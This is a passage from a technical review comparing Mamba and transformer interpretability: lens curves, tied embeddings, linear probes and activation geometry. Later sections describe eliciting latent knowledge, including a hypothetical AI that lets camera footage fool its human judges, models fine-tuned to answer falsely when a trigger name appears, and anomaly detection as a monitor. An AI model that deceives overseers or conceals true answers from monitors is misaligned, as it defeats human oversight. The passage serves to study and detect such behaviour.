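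This account would explain a gap that even a perfect translator could not close, but the evidence for it is limited. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, and the two Qwen3 models differ in size. Lopardo and colleagues ran each training setting only once. They also trained a tied model with its input gradients multiplied by five, which moved the matrix slightly towards an input matrix, but they report no lens results for that model. They caution that the higher divergence may not do meaningful harm, since later layers may compensate for it.

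Two of the divergences are also too large to be explained by the embeddings alone. If a lens gave all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, its divergence from the final distribution $p$ would be

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\mathrm{uniform}) = \log_2 V - H(p) \le \log_2 V$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of $p$. The limit is 15.6 bits for GPT-Neo and about 17.2 bits for Qwen3, whose vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens. The lenses on the tied models reached 17 and 25 bits, so they did worse than a uniform guess. A translator that ignored its input and always returned the same suitable vector should have done better. This suggests that training stopped well before the translators reached their best values.

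The same could have happened with Mamba. Paulo and colleagues used the short training recipe of Belrose and colleagues, which also caps the size of the gradient. Each translator starts as the identity, which gives a poor guess in an untied model but a confident prediction of the input token in a tied one, and the translator has to unlearn that prediction. The trajectory of the 130-million-parameter Mamba showed input tokens in the early layers even though it came from a tuned lens. The model's final distribution seldom favours the input token, so a fully trained translator should have learned to avoid it. Training the same translators for longer would test this and take little compute. If Mamba's curve moved down towards Pythia's, the gap would reflect the lens more than the model.

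### Other differences between the models

Besides tying its input and output embeddings, Mamba differs from Pythia and RWKV-4 in having twice as many blocks as a transformer of equal size. Comparing layers at the same fraction of total depth largely corrects for this. The correction would fail only if Mamba did a larger share of its computation in its later blocks than the other models do.

Mamba's lack of separate feed-forward blocks is a stronger rival explanation. The MLP in a transformer's first block can process each token separately and replace its embedding with something closer to a prediction. That would fit GPT-2's sudden loss of the input token despite its tied embedding matrix. A Mamba block has only a gate and a short convolution around its recurrence, so it may need several layers to do the same. RWKV-4 could use its channel mix as a transformer uses its MLP. Paulo and colleagues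 therefore compared Mamba with two models that both have feed-forward components and untied embeddings, so their comparison cannot separate the two possible causes. It does show that recurrence alone is not enough to produce the gap, since RWKV-4 is also recurrent.

Mamba may also actually form its predictions in later layers than a transformer does. Its early layers might use more of their capacity for writing to the recurrent state, which helps predictions at later tokens but not at the current one. A lens would then have high perplexity at those layers, however well its translators were trained. The regression experiments of Grazzi and colleagues show no sign of such a delay, since Mamba and the transformer improved their answers across layers in much the same way, but those models were small and did not process language.

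### A recurrent model with untied embeddings

A Mamba model with untied embeddings would help separate these explanations, and one has been public since 2024. In *Falcon Mamba*, Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) describe a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 Mamba-1 blocks and no attention. They kept its input and output embeddings separate throughout training and report that this improved performance at that scale.

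Small models tie their embeddings mainly to save parameters. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which has untied embeddings, the two matrices make up 73% of the model, as Lopardo and colleagues calculate. In the 2.8-billion-parameter version they make up 9%. The models discussed so far divide as follows:

| Model | Architecture | Embeddings | Separate feed-forward component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130M to 2.8B | recurrent | tied | no |
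| Falcon Mamba 7B | recurrent | untied | no |
| RWKV-4 | recurrent | untied | yes |
| Pythia | transformer | untied | yes |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B | transformer | tied | yes |

There appear to be no published lens curves for Falcon Mamba. If tying causes the gap, its first layers should not decode into the input token, and its tuned-lens curve should start about as low as that of an untied transformer. If the curve still starts high, the missing feed-forward blocks or a real delay in prediction become more likely explanations. The result would not be conclusive, because Falcon Mamba is also larger than the original Mamba models, was trained on 5.8 trillion tokens of different data and has extra normalisation inside its blocks.

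A cleaner experiment would be to train two Mamba models on the same data, one tied and one untied, and fit lenses to both until the translators stopped improving. This would be feasible at 130 million parameters, but untying would add a second matrix of about 39 million parameters, a 30% increase, so the experiment would also have to control for size.

### An unreadable layer that holds information

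Early layers can contain substantial information even when their lens perplexity is high. Shinde (2026) gives an example from Mamba-2 in *Density Field State Space Models*. Shinde compressed the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which has 48 layers and tied embeddings, by reducing most of its weights to one bit and training a small correction on top. All the layer-by-layer measurements come from this compressed model, which performs considerably worse than the original, with a perplexity of 49.2 instead of 14.3.

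The prompts asked for facts in categories such as capitals, languages and writers ("The capital of France is"). At each layer, Shinde averaged the residual-stream vectors of each category and assigned every prompt to the category with the nearest average, leaving that prompt out of the averages. Shinde also applied the logit lens at the same layers:

| Layer | Prompts assigned to the right category | Tokens from the logit lens |
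|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | "is", "coordinate" |
| 3 | 94% | "dust", "undle" |
| 15 | 94% | punctuation |
| 27 | 100% | "located" |
| 33 | 98% | "located", "author", "symbol" |
| 47 | 100% | punctuation |

At layer 3 the categories were already easy to tell apart, but the lens returned unrelated fragments. Subtracting the overall average from each category's average before decoding did not help at that layer. For the languages category, this procedure gave "anium" and "fect" at layer 3, but "English", "languages" and "German" at layer 33.

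The ranks of the correct answers followed a similar course. For the capital of France, "Paris" fell in rank over layers 0 to 11, rose rapidly between layers 15 and 31, and stayed between ranks 2 and 5 from layer 35 onwards. Only "four", the answer to two plus two, reached first place, at layer 31. The original model does not rank city names first either, so compression is not the reason the capitals missed first place.

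The 94% figure needs some care, partly because Shinde gives no sample size for the classifier. Shinde used 445 prompts in 19 categories to map how the categories are arranged, and 38 prompts in six categories to follow their separation through the layers. The classifier's sample cannot have been the set of 38, because a single error there would give 97.4%, which does not round to the 98% reported for layer 33. The early categories also follow wording more than meaning. At layer 2, continents and currencies, whose prompts all share one template, formed tight groups, while physics questions with varied wording did not group at all. The classifier may therefore mostly have recognised templates. Even so, the vector contained information about the template that the lens did not reveal, so an unreadable lens output is not evidence that information is missing.

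Tied embeddings explain little of this failure. The "is" at layer 1 may be the input token, since many of the prompts end with that word, but by layer 3 it was gone and the output was still meaningless. Shinde concludes that the early layers work in an abstract space with no mapping to the vocabulary, and rejects the idea that the coordinates merely drift between layers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Shinde did not train a tuned lens. Assigning each vector to the category with the nearest average draws flat boundaries between categories, so the categories are linearly separable at layer 3. An affine translator could in principle move each category's average to the direction of a fitting word, such as "author" for writers, which would make the layer readable.

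## Are facts as linearly readable in Mamba as in transformers?

In Shinde's compressed Mamba-2, a simple classifier could distinguish categories of facts at layers where the logit lens returned only fragments. Linear probes can detect such information without projecting activations onto the vocabulary. In the comparisons published so far, they recover facts from Mamba about as well as from transformers of similar size, even though the two kinds of model arrange their activations very differently. The significance of this similarity depends on the tasks used to test the probes.

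### How researchers train and score a probe

A linear probe reads a frozen model's activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token. For $m$ possible labels, it consists of a matrix $W$ with one column per label, plus a constant vector $c$:

$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W^\top h + c)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $c$, and the score is the probe's accuracy on examples kept out of training.

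A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) trained a small nonlinear probe to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Its input was the final recurrent state of Mamba-130M, averaged down to one number per channel. The probe was right on 69% of 1,043 held-out sentences, but only because it labelled every sentence acceptable and 69% of them were.

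Even a probe that beats the baseline may have learned the task by itself. If "dog" is always a noun, the probe needs only the identity of the word, and the model need not represent nouns at all. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task, which gives each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real task. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The gap between real and control accuracy is the probe's selectivity. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 labels, they found:

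| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank limited to 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer (nonlinear) | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The nonlinear probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the control, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the model. Limiting a linear probe's rank makes its accuracy more informative, because it leaves less room for memorisation and barely lowers accuracy.

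Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. In the model that Hewitt and Liang probed, the first layer scored slightly higher than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may score higher only because word identity is easier to read from it. A comparison between two architectures could be reversed in the same way.

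That model was ELMo, a recurrent network, and probing has a long history in such networks. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, put a linear classifier on the final state of an LSTM, the dominant recurrent network of the time, to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. The classifier erred in 0.83% of cases, and in about 17% when four nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb. They trained the network and classifier together, so this was a forerunner of probing rather than a test of a frozen model. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained separate classifiers on the hidden states of small recurrent networks that solved nested arithmetic, to test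 which intermediate results the networks kept. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied these diagnostic classifiers to a pretrained LSTM language model. From the memory cell of its upper layer, the classifiers predicted the verb's number with 91% accuracy in sentences where the model chose the right verb form, and with 65% where it chose the wrong one.

Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence and tested it at all the others. The classifier trained at the subject did poorly at later words, while those trained on the words between subject and verb worked well at each other's positions. The network kept the information after the subject but encoded it differently, so a probe could fail just because it was trained at a different position. Studies of Mamba also have to choose which positions in the text to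 probe.

### How Mamba and transformers spread their activations

The most detailed comparison for current models comes from Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. They paired the transformers Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B with Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, and ran all four on 1,500 passages of educational web text. This gave about 500,000 residual-stream vectors at each layer. Before training any probes, they measured how these vectors fill the available space.

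All three measures describe how evenly the vectors' variance is spread across directions. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th of $n$ directions. The simplest measure is the first principal component's share of the variance, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$.

The effective rank estimates how many directions are in real use. The version in *RankMe* (2022) takes the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix of vectors, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. It turns them into proportions and computes

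$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

If the vectors use $k$ directions equally and no others, the result is $k$.

Isotropy is the degree to which the vectors vary equally in all directions. The algorithm in *IsoScore* (2021) rescales the variances and measures their distance from a perfectly even set. Its steps simplify to

$$\mathrm{IsoScore} = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} - 1\right)$$

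which is 0 when all the variance lies along one direction and 1 when every direction has the same share. In a space of only four directions, the measures behave like this:

| Variance along each direction | Share on first component | Effective rank | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 25% | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97% | 2.2 | 0.02 |

Mamba and FalconMamba are closer to the first row, and the transformers are closer to the second. The Mamba models had a higher effective rank than transformers of the same size, except in the final layers. They also had much higher isotropy and a much smaller share of variance on the first component. The pattern held for both pairs of models, and for the transformers Llama 3 and Qwen2. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz repeated the measurements for the two 1.4B models on five different samples of text, the values changed by about half a percent on average.

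Attention probably causes the difference. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports that vectors also point in similar directions in speech transformers and in most of the vision transformers tested, so the statistics of language cannot fully explain the effect. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz saw variance concentrate after the attention layers of the hybrid model Jamba2.

These results may not hold for every recurrent model, since both Mamba models in the study use Mamba-1 blocks. Mamba-2's representations may be less isotropic, because a single coordinate dominates the length of its middle-layer vectors far more than in Mamba-1. This is only indirect evidence, however, since a large but nearly constant coordinate adds to the vectors' length but adds little to their variance.

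### Probes with a limited rank

If Mamba spreads its activations over more directions, it might also spread each concept over more directions. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested this by limiting how many directions a probe could use. They wrote the probe's matrix as a product

$$W = AB$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and $m$ columns. $A$ reduces the residual-stream vector to $r$ numbers, and $B$ predicts the label from those numbers alone. If a concept needs ten directions, accuracy should drop once $r$ falls below ten. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) had used this kind of search on earlier language models and found that some grammatical distinctions occupy very few directions, as few as three in the transformer BERT.

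The facts came from the TREx part of LAMA, a benchmark that *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced to test what language models know. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and comes with a Wikipedia sentence that expresses it. The dataset covers 41 relations, such as occupation, genre and official language. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained probes for each relation to predict the object, using up to 10,000 examples per relation, with 80% for training and 20% for evaluation.

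Probes of the same rank were about equally accurate on Mamba and the transformers at all layers, so a given fact seems to need about as many directions in one architecture as in the other. *RankMe* proposes using effective rank to predict, without labels, how useful a self-supervised model's representations will be, but probes were no more accurate on Mamba despite its higher effective rank.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then tested whether the transformers' dominant direction holds more factual information than the rest. For each relation, they computed the principal components of the activations and trained probes after removing the top $k$ components, or after keeping only those. In both tests, accuracy fell at similar rates for the two architectures. If the transformers had stored their facts mainly along the dominant direction, removing it should have lowered probe accuracy much more for them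 than for Mamba.

These results are limited evidence about whether facts are linearly readable, because Ben-Artzy and Schwartz read the activation at the last token of the object, when the model has just received the answer as input. In one of their examples, "The Simpsons is the longest-running American sitcom", the object to recover is *sitcom*. The probe could succeed just by recognising that word, even if the activation held no information about the programme.

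The paper reports no control task, and the usual one, from Hewitt and Liang, would not help much. It gives each word a random label, but here the true label already follows almost entirely from the word, so shuffling the labels would produce a task of nearly the same difficulty. The experiment shows that Mamba and transformers represent the identity of a word they have just read in subspaces of similar size. A test of whether they recall a fact would have to probe activations from before the object appears.

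### Why different geometry need not change accuracy

A linear probe can ignore directions that don't help it predict the label, however much the activations vary along them. If the correct label in the four-direction example depends only on whether the second coordinate is positive, a probe with weights (0, 1, 0, 0) is right every time in both rows of the table, and it gives zero weight to the direction with a variance of 97.

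More generally, suppose that an invertible matrix $M$ stretches and rotates all of a model's activations, so that $h$ becomes $Mh$. Changing the probe from $W$ to $M^{-\top} W$ then restores every score:

$$(M^{-\top} W)^\top M h = W^\top M^{-1} M h = W^\top h$$

The new probe also has the same rank as the old one. Two models could therefore differ arbitrarily in isotropy and in the share of variance on the first component, and still support the same linear probes at every rank.

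In practice, training makes this equivalence less exact. A probe needs large weights to read a label from a direction with very low variance, and a short training run may stop before the weights grow large enough. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained their probes for only five passes through the data, and the probes still did equally well. This suggests that the transformers' useful directions have enough variance for ordinary training to find them. The tests with principal components add information because they remove directions in order of variance, so stretching the space changes their results.

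A similar argument applies to cosine similarity, which measures how closely vectors point the same way. Wagh and Singh averaged the token outputs of Mamba-130M over each sentence and found a mean cosine similarity of 0.997 between sentences in a similarity benchmark. High cosine similarity is different from a lack of isotropy. If all vectors share a common part of length 10 and differ only by perpendicular parts of length 1, the cosine similarity between them is about 0.99, even if the small parts spread evenly in every direction. A probe can cancel the common part with its constant $c$. Wagh and Singh classified the sentiment of film reviews from the same averaged outputs with 84.4% accuracy. The transformer RoBERTa reached 87.7%, though unlike Mamba it reads text in both directions.

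Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also found that the two architectures arrange nearby activations in similar ways. For each of 10,000 tokens, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many the lists shared. The overlap between Mamba and Pythia was high at matching depths. They also compared whole sets of activations using centred kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1. Averaged over layers, the score was 0.78 on sentences about a single relation and 0.52 on general text. A probe for one relation only has to separate activations from sentences about that relation, where the two models are most similar.

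This local agreement appears early in training. Pythia's activations matched Mamba's after 5,000 steps, about 4% of Pythia's training. Its isotropy and the share of variance on its first component did not settle until about 25% of the way through.

### Facts that the text has not yet stated

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested factual recall by asking whether a single affine map could replace everything the model does between the residual-stream vector at the subject's last token and the model's answer. Starting at the subject avoids the problem of reading at the answer. In the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played", the vector comes from the end of the name, before "basketball" has appeared.

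The method comes from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023). If $s$ is the subject's vector and $F(s)$ is the model's output for a given relation, the approximation is

$$F(s) \approx \beta J_\rho\, s + b$$

$J$ is the derivative of $F$ with respect to $s$, averaged over five example subjects in this study, and $J_\rho$ keeps only its $\rho$ strongest directions. The constant $b$ is the average of what the derivative leaves out, and $\beta$ is a single number that rescales the result.

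Unlike a probe, this map is not trained on labels. It approximates the model's own computation, so it can do little to solve the task independently, although the researchers still search for the best layer, $\beta$ and $\rho$. The score, called faithfulness, is the share of facts for which the map gives the right answer when it replaces the model's computation. Information has to pass from the subject to the end of the prompt through attention in a transformer, and through the convolutions and recurrent states in Mamba.

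Sen Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8B with Pythia-2.8B on 26 factual relations. The faithfulness of the linear maps exceeded 50% for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Each map used only five examples, so a difference of one relation is too small to favour either model. In both models, the maps failed on relations with many possible answers.

The result is better evidence that the architectures are similar than that facts are linear. For more than half of the relations, the affine map missed at least half of the facts in both models. The original transformer study had found the same kind of failure. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method the study tested exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation.

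A linear probe may still be able to read the answer after such a failure, because the model may have computed the answer through nonlinear steps and stored it in a linearly readable form by the end of the prompt. The test measures whether the path from subject to answer is linear, while a probe detects whether the information is linearly available at one point along it. Neither method shows that the model uses what a probe can read, and neither covers the harder case of a model trained to give wrong answers.

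### Which layers are best to read

Mamba's final layer behaved differently from its other layers in another test by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the residual-stream vector into $r$ numbers and then reconstructs it. They replaced one token's vector with its reconstruction and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's output distribution changed.

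Mamba-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B degraded in similar ways at most layers. The correlation between their layer-by-layer curves was 0.86 with $r = 64$ and 0.91 with $r = 512$. A stricter measure, which also requires the values to agree, was 0.64 with $r = 64$ and 0.83 with $r = 512$, so the match was looser under strong compression. These figures exclude Mamba's last layer, where the same compression changed the output far more than in Pythia.

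Ben-Artzy and Schwartz do not explain this exception. Tied embeddings are one possible cause, since Mamba has them and Pythia does not. Running the same test on FalconMamba, whose embeddings are untied, could help check this. The sensitivity also concerns the model's output, not the probes, which did about equally well on both architectures at the last layer.

For many other tasks, the last layer is a poor place to read in either architecture. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, used the output of every layer as a representation of whole texts and scored it on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, and the best one often lay near the middle. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, depending on the model. An earlier paper by the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (Skean,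 Arefin and colleagues, 2024), gives average scores for one small model of each kind:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba 130M | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8% | 53.3% |

The gains of 4.0 and 3.5 points are similar, but the models differ in size, so the table cannot show which architecture has the better representations. Lens predictions, by contrast, improve all the way to the last layer. The final blocks specialise in choosing the next token, which may make other information about the text harder to read.

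Skean and colleagues also measured how widely the tokens of a single text spread out at each layer, using an entropy similar to the one behind effective rank. This entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stayed flatter in Mamba, which fits the results of Ben-Artzy and Schwartz. Despite this difference in geometry, the best layers for reading were again intermediate in both models.

In the earlier paper, Skean and colleagues suggest that a transformer's stronger compression may help it discard irrelevant detail. They compared Llama3-8B with an 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama scored 63.9% and Mamba-2 26.8%. Lower entropy in the intermediate layers correlated with better performance in Llama (−0.43), but Mamba-2 showed no such relationship. This is weak evidence about architecture because Mamba-2 scored barely above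 the 25% expected from guessing, and performance that is mostly guesswork would be unlikely to correlate with any property of the activations.

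## Can a probe recover the right answer when a recurrent model gives a wrong one?

The probes discussed so far extracted facts from models that had not been trained to get those facts wrong. A probe would be more useful when a model's output is false but its activations still contain the right answer. Paulo and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba that they had fine-tuned to make systematic errors. On average, linear probes on its residual stream recovered the right answers about as well as they did in a transformer of similar size, though that average includes several tasks with little or nothing to recover.

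### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to human judges. Some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look good. Christiano and colleagues argue that to predict such footage accurately, a model would have to take the swap or tampering into account somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such facts.

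An obvious approach is to train a "reporter" that reads the model's activations and answers questions about them. People can supply training answers only for questions they can check, so they have to hope that the reporter stays accurate on the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the model's representation of the situation into an answer, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching footage of it. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator.

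A linear probe is a very simple reporter with too little capacity to simulate a person, but its training can leave a similar ambiguity. If the model's output is correct on every training example, the probe may find a direction that tracks the truth or one that tracks what the model is about to output. To tell these apart, we need examples where the output is wrong and we know the right answer.

### Alice and Bob

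Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately trained models to give some wrong answers. They wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and fine-tuned eight transformers on each set separately, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a plausible but wrong rule when it contains Bob.

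In the addition task, Bob's rule counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high. The equation 31 + 46 = 77 is true for Alice and false for Bob, while 31 + 46 = 87 is false for Alice and true for Bob. Other wrong sums, such as 31 + 46 = 72, are false for both, so Bob's rule doesn't simply reverse the truth, and the two names share many answers.

The probe trains only on Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter of the set). The main test uses Bob's hard questions (the hardest quarter), so the name changes and the questions get harder at the same time. For addition, difficulty depends on the size of the smaller number.

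The score is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score well below 0.5 means that the probe systematically prefers false examples. Because Alice and Bob often agree, even a probe that copies Bob's output can score above 0.5. Mallen and colleagues therefore also report the share of the performance gap that a probe recovers:

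$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is roughly the score of the model's own output with Bob in the prompt, and the ceiling is roughly its score with Alice. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap. Without the change in difficulty, the best probe recovered 89%.

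These results depend on the layer. In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, whereas in later layers they sometimes followed the output. Mallen and colleagues therefore choose the earliest layer $\ell$ that satisfies

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(\ell) - 0.5 \ \ge\ 0.95\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

on validation data that resemble the training data. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule selects the earliest layer that scores at least 0.88.

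Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's wrong labels. These probes tended to keep predicting Bob's answers even when the prompt named Alice, and Paulo and colleagues report the same for Mamba. The activations seem to contain both answers, whichever name is in the prompt. A probe therefore finds whichever answer it was trained on, so it needs correct labels to recover the right one.

### Mamba and a matched transformer

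For the replication, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba 2.8b-slimpj and the transformer BTLM-3b-8k on eleven of the tasks. Both models were pretrained on the SlimPajama text collection, so a difference between them is unlikely to come from the pretraining data. The table gives the average AUROC of each kind of probe when trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

| Probe | How it finds its direction | Mamba | BTLM |
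|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Fits the weights that best predict the labels | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference-in-means | Subtracts the average activation of false examples from that of true ones | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Takes the same difference, but plays down directions in which activations vary widely within each class | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Reads each question twice, once with each possible answer attached | 0.76 | 0.71 |
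| Difference-in-means on contrast pairs | Applies the subtraction to the same paired activations | no result | no result |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | Seeks consistent probabilities for the two versions of a question, without labels | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Contrastive clustering (CRC) | Takes the main direction of variation in the differences between the two versions, without labels | 0.71 | 0.68 |

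Paulo and colleagues name all seven methods but report scores for only six. Difference-in-means comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which calls it mass-mean probing. Both unlabelled methods come from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be the probe's probabilities for the two versions of a question, only one of which can be true. CCS then minimises

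$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the CCS loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from always outputting 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.0025. Neither CCS nor CRC determines which end of its direction means "true", so both still require a few labelled examples.

CCS and CRC need so few labels that we could also fit them on all questions, including Bob's hard ones. On Mamba, this lowered CCS's score from 0.71 to 0.54 and CRC's from 0.71 to 0.69, and BTLM's scores fell by similar amounts. Mallen and colleagues had already found that both methods did worse on their transformers when fitted this way.

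For logistic regression on contrast pairs, the table lists BTLM's score as 0.71, the average of the task scores in Paulo and colleagues' appendix. Their published summary lists 0.52, and they repeat that figure in the conference version. The last task score in the appendix, for squaring, is also 0.52, so the summary's figure probably comes from the wrong column. With the correct average, Mamba's lead over BTLM for this probe shrinks from 0.24 to 0.05.

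Mamba scores slightly higher than BTLM with every method, but this is weak evidence that its activations are easier to read. Most of its lead with difference-in-means comes from one set of science questions, SciQ. Without SciQ, the averages are 0.77 for Mamba and 0.76 for BTLM. The lead is larger with logistic regression, but BTLM seems to be the unusual model there. When each model's own output sets the floor and ceiling, logistic regression recovers about 66% of the gap in Mamba and 44% in BTLM, while Mallen and colleagues report 68% for their transformers. For difference-in-means, the three figures are 76%, 70% and 69%. Mamba thus falls within the normal range for transformers, although the comparison is rough because some of the earlier study's models were much larger.

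### Results by task

An average over eleven tasks does not show how often the probes corrected a wrong output. For each name, the next table adds the score of Mamba's own output on hard questions, measured against the correct answers. Both probe columns use difference-in-means on Bob's hard questions.

| Task | What Bob's rule checks | Output with Alice (Mamba) | Output with Bob (Mamba) | Probe on Mamba | Probe on BTLM |
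|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capitals | largest city in the region | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Northern hemisphere | longitude above zero | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| SciQ | answer occurs in the passage | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Review sentiment | any positive word | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Implication or contradiction | any negation word | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Book authors | correct first name | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
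| Addition | first digit one too high | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Subtraction | first digit one too high | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | first digit one too high | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Modular addition | first digit one too high | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Squaring | first digit one too high | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Sentiment has the highest probe score, 0.98, but it is not the best evidence of latent knowledge because Mamba's own output already scored 0.86 on that task with Bob in the prompt. On capitals and implication, the output scored the same with both names, so there was no drop in score for a probe to recover. Mallen and colleagues had also found that their models had trouble learning Bob's labels for capitals.

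The authors task is more convincing. With Bob in the prompt, the output scored 0.21, far worse than guessing, but the probe scored 0.82 on the same questions, close to the model's 0.87 with Alice. In five tasks (hemisphere, authors, addition, subtraction and squaring), Bob's name lowered the score of Mamba's output by more than 0.2. Averaged over these five, the output scored 0.86 with Alice and 0.38 with Bob, and the probe scored 0.73. The corresponding figures for BTLM were 0.85, 0.39 and 0.70, so by this narrower measure, too, the probe works about equally well on both architectures.

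Probes scored near chance on both modular addition and squaring, but apparently for different reasons. On modular addition, which here means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, both models scored only 0.59 even with Alice in the prompt, so there was little knowledge to elicit. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) recommends confirming that a model can perform a task before studying how it represents the task, because otherwise noise can look like a complicated representation.

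The probes themselves failed on squaring. Mamba scored 0.77 with Alice, and BTLM 0.76, but none of the probes on either model did much better than guessing on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues' probes recovered between 59% and 76% of the gap on squaring, so the task is not impossible for probes. The problem may be the rule for choosing a layer, which is meant to find the earliest layer that does well on easy questions. That layer could be too early for hard questions. Small squares such as 144 are common in text, so a model might recognise them in an early layer and work out larger ones only later. Scores from every layer would test this explanation, but Paulo and colleagues report them only for the chosen layer.

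In multiplication, the probe scored 0.87, while the model's own output scored 0.63 with Alice. The activations evidently contained information that the output did not reflect. They may not have contained the exact product, because a rough estimate is enough to reject a result whose first digit is one too high.

### Detecting Bob's prompts

A monitor could also flag unusual activations without trying to recover the right answer. Mallen and colleagues call this mechanistic anomaly detection. For each question, they collect the outputs of the probes at all layers into one vector $x$. They then fit a Gaussian distribution to the vectors from Alice's easy questions, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and score any new question by its Mahalanobis distance from that distribution:

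$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for how the layers normally vary together. Suppose there are only two layers, and on Alice's questions both probe outputs average zero, each with a variance of 4, and have a correlation of 0.9. A question with outputs 2 and 2 is at a distance of 1.0, while one with outputs 2 and −2 is at 4.5 because the layers normally agree. Bob's questions could produce such a conflict if a middle layer contains the right answer and a late layer contains the wrong one.

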